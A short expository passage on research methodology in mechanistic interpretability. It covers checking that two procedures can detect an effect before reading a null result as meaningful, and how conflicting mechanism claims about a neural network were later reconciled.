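A disagreement also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of each procedure, and both procedures have to be able to detect the effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues could check for detection because they studied small transformers whose two rules were known to use different components. Without such a check, a finding of no difference may only mean that the test was insensitive.

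Contradictory studies can lead to a better explanation if someone investigates why they disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly correct, but that their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.
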